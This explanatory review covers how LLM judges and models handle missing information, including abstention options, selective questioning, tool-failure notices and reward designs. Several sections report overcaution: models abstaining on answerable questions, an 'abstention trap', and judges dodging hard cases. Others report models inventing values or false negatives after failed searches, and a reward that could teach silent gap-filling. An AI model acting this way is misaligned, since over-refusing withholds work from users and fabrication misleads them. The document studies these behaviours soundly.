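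The medical judges may have overlooked the gap, as judges did with facts missing from clinical notes, rather than rewarded confidence. Giving a judge the same confident reply to a complete question and to a shortened one would help distinguish these explanations. A judge that passed both equally often would be overlooking the gap. If it noted what was missing and still preferred the confident reply to a cautious one, it would be rewarding confidence.

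Using hedging only to break ties may still discourage it if developers train a model on such verdicts. If the model loses every tied comparison when it says "I think", training would discourage the phrase, even if no judge ever marks a hedged answer wrong.

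## How can an evaluator report a gap instead of scoring it?

An evaluator can report a gap by answering "cannot assess", by giving the range of scores that would be possible depending on the missing facts, or by asking for those facts. If it gives only a single score, such as 4 out of 10 for an electrician's job application, a recruiter can't tell whether the application was poor or just had too little information to judge.

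Suppose a judge checks an application against 100 equally weighted criteria and finds 60 met, 20 not met and 20 that it cannot assess. The scoring software can leave out the last 20 and report 75% (60 out of 80), count them as failures and report 60%, or report the range of possible scores, 60–80%. If the pass mark is 70%, the applicant passes under the first method and fails under the second, while the range shows that the decision depends on the missing facts. If the pass mark is 50%, the range shows that the applicant passes whatever the missing facts are.

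### What becomes of a "cannot assess" verdict

The Autorubric toolkit from Rao and Callison-Burch skips unassessed criteria by default, but it can also count them as zero, treat them as failures, or award partial credit. With half credit, the applicant described above would score 70%, which amounts to assuming that half of the 20 unassessed criteria would be met.

Skipping the criteria a judge marks "cannot assess" rewards applicants for hiding their weaknesses. An applicant who meets 60 criteria and admits failing the other 40 scores 60%. If the same applicant says nothing about 20 of those failures, and the judge marks them "cannot assess", the score rises to 75% (60 of 80). But if the judge can't assess any criterion, the application scores 0 under Autorubric's published formula, the same as one that fails every criterion.

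Counting a gap as "not met" hurts the applicant when the missing information is about a qualification, but it can help them when it is about a fault. Autorubric allows criteria with negative weights, which describe faults such as "the applicant's licence has been revoked". If the CV doesn't say whether the licence has been revoked and the software records "not met", the applicant avoids the penalty.

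The judge also has to choose "cannot assess", and Autorubric's default instructions discourage this. An abridged version of the prompt tells the judge to use the verdict "rarely", for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text, and defines "unmet" to mean that the thing described is not present. A judge following these instructions will probably answer "unmet" for a legible CV that lists no licence. That answer is correct if the criterion is "The CV lists a licence", but it may be false if the criterion is "The applicant holds a licence". An employer who wants the judge to flag the gap would need to say so in the prompt.

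How researchers treat "cannot assess" verdicts also changes how accurate a judge appears. Rao and Callison-Burch give an invented example in their paper on agreement metrics, in which a person and a judge each label the same 100 items. Each marks 20 items "cannot assess", but only 10 items get that verdict from both. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
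|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out items that either one couldn't assess | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

The judge looks best when the researchers leave out the items on which it abstained or should have abstained. Only the third method counts all 20 disagreements about whether an item could be assessed. The first figure describes the judge's performance on all 100 items only if abstentions are unrelated to how hard the items are, and they usually won't be. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend naming the method and reporting the abstention rate with every agreement figure.

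### How often judges use the option

Most LLM judges hardly ever abstain on questions where doctors sometimes do. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) collected 19,000 short answers to medical questions. Ten physicians shared the work of marking them "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and nine language models marked them all. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. Of those seven, only GPT-5 Nano abstained noticeably more often on the hardest questions, where it abstained on 11 of 800 answers.

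The two models that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. On a core set of 200 questions, Gemini matched the physicians' majority verdict 88% of the time, about as often as a single physician matched the majority of the other nine. Nothing in its verdicts marked the 12% where it disagreed. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained most (6.4% and 4.2%) and agreed least with the physicians, and Qwen abstained slightly less on hard questions than on easy ones. So a judge that abstains more isn't necessarily better at recognising doubtful cases.

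The study provides less evidence about missing information than the word "abstain" suggests, because the instructions reserved that label for raters who lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer. An answer too vague to assess counted as incorrect. Abstention rates also varied widely among the physicians. On the hardest questions, the middle half ranged from 7% to 41%, so there was no single human rate for the models to match.

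Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested how judges score answers to questions about pictures when some of the material is missing. The judges gave scores from 1 to 10. The researchers then blanked out the picture, the question or both, or swapped one of them for something unrelated. In one case, the answer was a calculation using numbers from the picture, and the judge still praised the reasoning when the picture was missing, although it could no longer check the numbers.

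Lee and colleagues then repeated the test with three judges that could answer "N/A". LLaVA-Critic-7B did so for 6.5% of the altered items, GPT-5 mini for 17.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B for 26.1%. These overall rates look low partly because some alterations, such as rotating the picture, removed no information needed for scoring. When the picture, the question or both were missing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "N/A" nearly half the time.

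Where the judges did give a score, Lee and colleagues measured how far it fell as a share of the largest possible fall:

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

where y is the score with all the material and ŷ the score without some of it, and a rise counts as zero. An answer that drops from 9 to 7 loses two of a possible eight points, or 0.25. For items with material missing, GPT-5 mini's average was 0.22 when it had to give a score. When it could answer "N/A", the average for the items it still scored was 0.15. Qwen's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. The judges therefore seem to have used "N/A" mainly for items that they would otherwise have marked down, while continuing to overlook the gap in many of the others.

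An answer doesn't get worse because the judge can't see the picture it refers to, so "N/A" is more accurate than a score of 3. Lee and colleagues instead treat a lower score as the right response to a missing picture.

A judge can also signal doubt by reporting its confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The classifiers could abstain when the permitted answers included "cannot assess", but had to give a level when the researchers asked for one on a scale. Abstentions didn't count towards accuracy, as in the first row of the table above.

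On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, the classifiers were wrong more often when they were less confident, so an evaluator could pass doubtful cases to a second judge. This saved money, but even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. One reason is that the judges made the same mistakes. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A second judge seems even less likely to help when the first is unsure because a fact is missing, since both read the same incomplete file.

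### Asking only when the answer could matter

Vera Zúñiga divides the work between a language model, which reads the patient's notes, and ordinary software, which decides whether the missing facts matter. The system works in four steps:

1. For each item in a medical score, the model records whether the notes show the finding as present, absent or unknown. It also gives a confidence level and the exact words that support its reading.
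2. The software searches the notes for those words. If they aren't there, it changes the item to unknown.
3. The software works out every total that the unknown items allow. If all of these totals fall in the same risk category, it reports that category.
4. If they don't, the software asks the clinician about an unknown item that could change the category, then recalculates. If no available answer can settle the category, it abstains.

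CURB-65, a score for patients with pneumonia, is an example of how this reduces the number of questions. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and older age. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 means moderate risk, and 3 or more means high risk. If only the urea result is missing, the other four items can total anywhere from 0 to 4. The software prompts for the result at two of these five totals, 1 and 2, because only there would an extra point change the risk level.

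| Points from known findings | Possible totals | Risk | Ask for urea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Low | No |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | High | No |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | High | No |

When two items are missing, the answer to the first may make the second unnecessary. If a patient scores no points on the known items, and urea and confusion are both unknown, the total could be 0, 1 or 2. If the urea is normal, the total can't exceed 1, so the software reports low risk without requiring the confusion item.

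Vera Zúñiga tested the system on 1,200 invented emergency patients and six medical scores, with a simulated clinician answering the questions. In half of the cases, the notes didn't contain enough information to determine the category. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for every row of the table except the one in which Claude Opus 5.5 handled the whole task. The last column comes from a second test, in which the clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly.

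| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Risk rated too low | Correct with unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Ask only what could matter | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Same, and confirm doubtful readings | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 throughout | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% |

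The results supported the first of Vera Zúñiga's four hypotheses, that asking selectively would take far fewer questions without losing accuracy. The second was that a model handling the whole task would ask pointless questions and answer too soon. Opus did ask pointless questions (9.5% of its total), but it answered too soon in only 0.2% of cases, or 2.7% with the unreliable clinician.

The third hypothesis was that recording "unknown" separately would prevent the system from silently treating missing findings as absent. The results support this too, but the comparison almost guaranteed that result, because the alternative method treated every missing finding as normal by design. The comparison therefore shows how much harm that rule can do, but not how often a model would make the same mistake on a form with only "yes" and "no". Even with "unknown" available, Haiku treated a missing finding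 as absent about once in every 45 patients. A small local model, Qwen3.5-9B, marked as unknown 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, so the software could still ask about any that mattered.

The fourth hypothesis was that asking the clinician to confirm doubtful readings would catch errors with little extra effort. Accuracy rose slightly, but Haiku had made so few errors that the gain could be due to chance.

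With the unreliable clinician, treating missing facts as normal appears to be the most accurate method, because Vera Zúñiga counted every abstention as a wrong answer and a system that rarely asks rarely receives "I don't know". When the selective method did give a category, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with 89–91% for the method that assumed normal findings. The method that assumed normal findings also still underestimated the risk for 8.4% of patients.

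The system needs a scoring rule with fixed points and thresholds. It would work for the 100-criterion application above, but not for a judge asked for an overall impression of an applicant, because no rule determines how much a missing licence could change that impression.

### Interviews that look for missing evidence

An evaluator without fixed thresholds can still track its uncertainty. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a hiring system in which one language model interviews the applicant and another judges. For each rubric item, such as programming ability, the judge estimates the probabilities that the applicant's level is low, medium or high. It bases its first estimates on the CV and revises them after each answer.

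In one example, an applicant's CV said that they had deployed a fraud-detection model. In the interview, the applicant explained that the employer had never used the model because of a reorganisation. The judge withdrew the credit it had given for the deployment but didn't treat the correction as a sign of poor ability. A simple score could easily hide that distinction, since it would fall whether the judge withdrew credit or found evidence of poor ability.

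Stuart and colleagues also tested what probabilities the judge assigned when it had no evidence. They added an item from an unrelated job to each rubric, for example a salesperson's item to a graphic designer's rubric. The judge passed if it gave each of the three levels a probability within four percentage points of one-third. The two versions of the judge passed 87% and 80% of the time.

Some of the failures may have been reasonable, because an omission can be evidence. Few graphic designers are expert salespeople, and those who are would have some reason to say so on a CV. If a designer's CV doesn't mention sales, a judge that leaned towards "low" might therefore be right, even though it would fail the test.

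In 180 simulated interviews of 12 questions each, the system correctly identified the applicant's ability profile, from six preset options, 76.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% from the CV alone. The researchers paired every CV with all six profiles, so anyone guessing from the CV alone would be right one time in six, and the 16.7% doesn't measure how informative real CVs are. The 76.1% shows that the questions drew out information, but a language model played the applicants, and real people may be less forthcoming or may exaggerate.

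An interviewer given the rubric changed the judge's beliefs more than one without it. Adding the judge's current probabilities made little further difference, perhaps because the interviewer could already infer from the conversation what was missing.

### Telling a model that a search has failed

Some evaluators look up missing facts with a search tool, but a failed search can also cause them to miss a gap. An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none is relevant, so the model may not detect that the search has failed. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that searching made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

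An empty result can mislead a model too. In *SilentProbe* (2026), models used tools to query databases without knowing their category names, and 94 of 192 runs ended with no records. Most final replies included some caution, but in 41% of these cases the user received a false negative, such as an answer of "0", and in 12% the model invented a figure. The false negatives resemble the over-closure in CROWN-QA, because the models took a failed query as proof that there was nothing to find.

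Models detect failures more often when a tool reports an error explicitly. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that models treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. In AbsenceBench, markers showing where lines had been removed similarly helped models list the missing lines.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested whether such a notice would make models abstain. They took 557 questions and a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and deleted the articles that contained the answers. In one version, the search tool returned its usual irrelevant passages. In another, it returned a notice that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. In a third, the notice also advised the model to try a different query or answer "unknown". In a fourth, they left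 the tool unchanged but told the model at the start to answer "unknown" if it lacked evidence. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Model | Usual passages | Notice | Notice with advice | Instruction at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
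| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | not tested |

The notice had a large effect on the two Qwen models and a moderate effect on Haiku. Across the three models, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Hedged warnings were much less useful. When the tool returned the irrelevant passages with a note that they might be unreliable, Qwen3-8B and Haiku abstained at most about five percentage points more often than with no note.

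Sonnet and Opus mostly ignored the notice and answered from memory, and their answers were correct for about 39% of the questions. A correct answer from memory may satisfy someone who wants to know a film's release date, but a judge checking whether a document supports a claim shouldn't fill gaps in the document from memory. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, behaved worse. In 72% of its wrong answers after a notice, its reasoning referred to findings the tool had never returned.

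A model that can't finish a task because a tool has failed can still keep the rest of its work. Under the criteria in *AgentAbstain* (2026), it counts as abstaining if it reports the failure and clearly labels the parts of its output that nobody can verify, but not if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

These tests gave the notice only when the answer was missing. A working search tool would have to detect missing answers itself, which Chandradevan and colleagues found difficult. The best detector they tried used a language model to check whether the passages were relevant. With Qwen3-8B, it gave a notice for 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also for 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A model that abstains whenever it receives a notice will therefore sometimes abstain when it could have found the answer.

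### The cost of leaving a verdict open

Asking questions takes time, and less complete records require more questions. In a further test by Vera Zúñiga, the selective method asked about 0.3 questions per patient when 10% of the items were missing, and 2.2 when half were. An emergency doctor might tolerate the lower number more easily. The employer's equivalent is a 12-question interview for every applicant, including those who would be rejected whatever they answered.

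Some cases will remain unresolved however good the evaluator's questions are. With the unreliable clinician, every method that relied on questions lost 12–16 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because a single "don't know" left the risk category undecided. Assigning those patients to the highest risk still possible is safe, but it overestimated the risk for about one patient in ten. In 584 published case reports, the recorded facts settled the category for only 52% of patients, and for 13% of those assessed with the HEART score. If nobody could answer questions, a hospital using this method on similar records would get no definite category for about half of its patients.

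A verdict of "cannot assess" can also become a penalty later. If a recruiter interviews only applicants with complete files, it has the same effect as "not met". An electrician who forgot to list a licence benefits from the verdict only if someone asks them about the licence.

A judge may also abstain to avoid hard decisions. A judge that is right on 95% of 80 easy cases and 60% of 20 hard ones has an overall accuracy of 88%. If it abstains on all the hard cases, its accuracy on the cases it answers is 95%, but a person still has to decide the other 20. Developers who looked only at accuracy on answered cases would prefer the judge that abstains, even if they wanted a judge specifically for the hard cases. Philipp and colleagues therefore call for judges that defer the cases they are likely to get wrong, not just judges that abstain more.

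An evaluation can check for evasion by requiring the judge to give a provisional verdict with every abstention. If those verdicts are right as often as its other verdicts, the judge is probably avoiding decisions it could make. This check is less reliable when a fact is really missing, because the provisional verdict may be a lucky guess. For scores with fixed points, a better check is to calculate the range of possible totals, as in ClinDet-Bench, because the range shows exactly which abstentions were unnecessary.

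## Can models be trained to flag gaps?

Training can make language models much more likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information, and a small model can learn this from a single example. The main risk is over-flagging, where the model abstains even when it has the information it needs. Most of the evidence concerns models that answer questions or carry out requests, and very little concerns judges.

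### What models do without this training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that no model should answer outright. In an example from the paper, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the user asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Missing information is only one reason to abstain in the benchmark. Others include false premises and questions that nobody can answer. The benchmark also covers flagging, because it counts asking for the weight or answering with a caveat as abstaining.

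The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Model size had almost no effect on recall. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. Training models to reason at length before answering lowered abstention by 24% on average in the two models tested. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of these models reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

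They also followed one model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training. The early stages improved abstention for most kinds of question but reduced it when the context was incomplete, perhaps because the training data contained few such examples.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones still miss many gaps. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, a leaderboard for the benchmark's unanswerable maths problems, gives recall of 67.9% for GPT-5.2 and 62.3% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. None of the three abstained on an answerable problem. The percentages would fit a sample of only 53 unanswerable problems, so the ranking means little. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ* gives the same models recall of 84–100% on questions that invite a stereotype when the text doesn't settle the answer. More reasoning may still make models worse at abstaining.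 *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, found that the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

### Why models fill in gaps they have noticed

Reasoning models often identify missing information but answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with the initial rate left out. A model typically notes the omission within a few sentences, then makes up a rate, calculates for thousands of words and states an exact price. When Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu blame training that mostly rewards models for reaching a final answer.

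Long reasoning gives a model more chances to guess missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues, reports that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify a gap. They often went on to estimate the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus.

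Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward for stopping soon after noticing the gap:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers a complete question or abstains on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first in which the model notes that information is missing. A second language model looks for that sentence. If no such sentence exists, the last term is zero.

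A model that notes a gap in its fifth sentence scores about 0.92 if it abstains after the sixth. If it continues to the twentieth, it scores about 0.63 for abstaining and about 0.13 for inventing a value and answering. A model that invents a value without ever mentioning the gap scores 0.5, so training with this formula could in principle teach a model to fill gaps silently, although abstaining correctly always scores higher.

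The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Some were school maths problems with one quantity removed, and the rest came from AbstentionBench. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average according to the main text, though the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter.

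The loss on solvable problems may be larger than that average suggests. In a table of results on maths problems, accuracy for three of the models falls from 92–95% partway through training to 72–76% at the end.

Shorter reasoning also doesn't seem to explain most of the gain in abstention. The researchers tried a simpler reward that gave credit only for the right outcome, which barely shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions. On the maths problems, the four models trained this way abstained on an average of 71% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69% for the efficiency reward. On AbstentionBench, leaving out subjective questions and false premises, the smaller models abstained on 85% with the simpler reward and 77% with the efficiency reward, up from 69% before training. The simpler reward lowered accuracy on the benchmark's answerable questions by 3 points, while the efficiency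 reward didn't lower it. So the models probably learned to abstain mainly because both rewards gave credit for it, while the efficiency term mostly reduced computation.

### Scoring right, wrong and abstaining answers separately

The efficiency reward gives no more credit for an unnecessary abstention than for a wrong answer. Other schemes score the two differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses

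R = 1 for a right answer, r_abs for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer

where the developer chooses r_abs. If it is 0, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 50% sure, as in an exam that deducts a point for each mistake.

*TruthRL* (2025) shows how such a reward changes what a model can learn through GRPO. Suppose a model gives two responses to a question, one that says "I don't know" and one that makes up an answer. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both 0, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-way reward they score 0 and −1, and training reinforces the abstention. In the experiments, right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while three-way rewards preserved it.

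The same values can also teach a model to abstain on everything, according to *KARL* (2026). Early in training, most answers to hard questions are wrong, so abstaining scores best. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all the responses score 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and the model keeps abstaining. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) notes that several research groups have run into this "abstention trap".

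*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model 1 point for answering correctly or openly expressing uncertainty, and 0 for answering wrongly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model could earn full marks by always expressing uncertainty, so the scheme relies on training that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible.

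These rewards mostly deal with facts that a model doesn't know, rather than facts missing from the material. A model can know a lot about electricians and still be unable to tell whether a particular applicant holds a licence. For missing premises, prompting alone can provide much of the benefit of training. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), a small Llama model's success rate on maths problems with missing information rose from 17.0% to 43.8% with a prompt, and to 49.3% with reinforcement learning over several turns.

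### Training models to say why they abstain

When a model gives a reason for a gap, the next person or model knows what to do about it. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give such reasons in Shopify's assistant for online merchants, where a coordinating model passes requests to smaller, specialised ones. One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old, but the system had no filters for gender or age. The untrained system searched its customer tags for those words and reported that it had found no such customers, which gave the merchant a false "none". The trained model replied that the filters were unavailable.

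There are four possible reasons:

- The request is ambiguous.
- The input is insufficient, meaning that the intention is clear but the model needs more information.
- The model lacks the capability.
- The request should have gone to a different model.

Human annotators first labelled 1,202 requests. Xie and colleagues used these labels to refine the instructions for four LLM judges, which then labelled real requests from the assistant. A request became an abstention example only if all the judges agreed on the reason. The final training set had 13,853 examples, of which 1,086 were abstentions, each with a category and a short explanation. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-32B to reproduce the desired responses.

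The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%, while describing the four reasons in a prompt raised it only to 70.5%. All the improvement in judging what merchants meant came from the model that builds customer lists. About 24% of its requests called for abstention, compared with fewer than 2% for the business statistics model, which stayed the same on that measure.

Human experts then reviewed 2,000 further requests. The trained models were right in 93% of the cases where they abstained, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests that called for it. Together with the overall accuracy of 93%, these figures imply that the models wrongly abstained on about 1% of the requests they could have handled.

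The reasons themselves are less dependable. Xie and colleagues measured how often the LLM judges confused them, but not how often the trained models did. The judges correctly identified "insufficient input" 58–77% of the time and "ambiguous" 33–83%, compared with 83–92% for the other two. They often mistook insufficient input for a missing capability or a solvable request. Requiring unanimous labels should have kept many of these mistakes out of the training data, but probably also removed some of the hardest examples. The difference between the reasons would matter to an employer, because "no licence listed" means somebody should ask the applicant, while "cannot search the licensing register" means the model needs access to another tool.

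### The cost of over-flagging

A trained model can miss fewer gaps by abstaining more often on everything. Li and Gu measured both missed gaps and abstentions on answerable questions. They trained a model to respond, without a prompt, as it would if prompted to abstain on unanswerable questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
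|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| None, but with the prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 problems, complete and incomplete | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| 672 incomplete problems | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| The payphone problem alone | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The payphone problem was useful because its rate was missing. When the researchers restored the rate and trained the model on the complete problem, it did no better on unanswerable questions than before. Training on other incomplete problems also helped, but two of them raised false abstention to 6.5% and 6.8%.

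When most files are complete, even a modest rate of false abstention can make many of a model's abstentions unnecessary. In one test of the efficiency reward, the trained Qwen model abstained on 83.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.4% of answerable ones. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, about two-thirds of its abstentions would be unnecessary. The share would be about a quarter for Li and Gu's model trained on the payphone problem.

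Some of the latest models flag gaps too often even without this training. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests whether models can use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land, and always allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer. When the evidence was insufficient, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36. But on answerable questions that involved recognising something, Opus abstained in 4.2% of runs and Astra in 38.8%, mostly without looking at an image. The two would have scored almost the same on a test with only unanswerable questions.

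*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was available, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Some abstentions may have reflected a real lack of knowledge, but they were a poor indicator of whether the right answer was there.

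A faulty judge can also cause over-flagging in the model it helps train. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used LLM judges to reward models for answering questions or abstaining. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The resulting model refused 98% of new questions of that kind, but answered 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the problem.

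A model can flag gaps without over-flagging, though. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to 18 data-analysis tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose it in 59% of runs when the researchers withheld data and never when it had the original data.

### Matched complete and incomplete cases

Suppose a developer trains a screening model on complete CVs from one recruitment agency and incomplete CVs from another. The model could learn to flag the second agency's layout instead of the missing information. If each CV appears once with a required licence and once without it, the layout no longer indicates which CVs are incomplete. CROWN-QA pairs its questions for much the same reason. The training set should also include CVs that omit a licence for jobs that don't require one, so that the model learns to ignore gaps that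 don't matter.

Complete cases also make it possible to penalise a model for abstaining unnecessarily. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a reward that does this.

Li and Gu's results are a partial objection, because training only on incomplete problems barely increased false abstention. But their method had another safeguard, because the model was learning to imitate a prompted copy of itself that already answered complete questions well. A reward for abstaining has no such safeguard, so a model trained only on incomplete cases would never be rewarded for answering. Even with Li and Gu's method, only a test that includes complete cases can show how much over-flagging a particular example causes.

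*AgentAbstain* is such a test for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed with the second. A model passes a pair only if it completes the first task and abstains on the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, or at most 25%.

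The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. When the change was a missing detail in the request, scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Paired scores also show differences that a simple success rate would hide. Gemini 3 Flash correctly handled 91.7% of the tasks it should have completed and 43.6% of those it should have declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 handled 76.5% and 79.0%.

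The timing of a flag matters too. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Similarly, a screening system that rejects an applicant and then notes that the licence status was unclear has flagged the gap too late to help.

### Training judges

The closest evidence on judges comes from reward models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they prepared some sets of passages that included the one with the answer, and others that left out both that passage and any others on the same topic. They then trained reward models to prefer an attempted answer when the passage was there and an abstention when it wasn't.

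The best version of one model, Ministral-8B, chose the preferred response in 84.9% of test pairs, up from 59.3% before training. A random choice would be right half the time. The pairs also tested other qualities, such as whether an answer was complete, so the score doesn't only measure how well the model handles missing information.

Most of the improvement came after the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar. Abstentions tend to be much shorter than answers, so a reward model can appear to recognise missing evidence when it is responding to length. Training on the original legal pairs alone raised accuracy only to 61.9%. With the rewritten responses, it rose to 81.8%, and adding general examples brought it to 84.9%. If the rewritten abstentions shared stock phrases, the model may have learned to recognise those instead. Anyone who trains a judge on CVs with and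 without a licence should check for similar clues, such as a blank line where the licence used to be.

These reward models also differ from a judge screening applicants, because they learn to give credit to an answer that admits a gap, not to report a gap in the material they are scoring. Crediting such answers could help with the lenient medical judges that passed answers to half a question. The judges in EARS do label requests as having insufficient input, but Xie and colleagues improved them by revising their instructions, not by training them.

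A developer could train a judge more directly on the four versions of the electrician's CV. The judge would earn credit for flagging the version that omits the licence and the one that says its status is unknown, and would lose credit for flagging the two that state it. None of these studies trained a judge on such a set.
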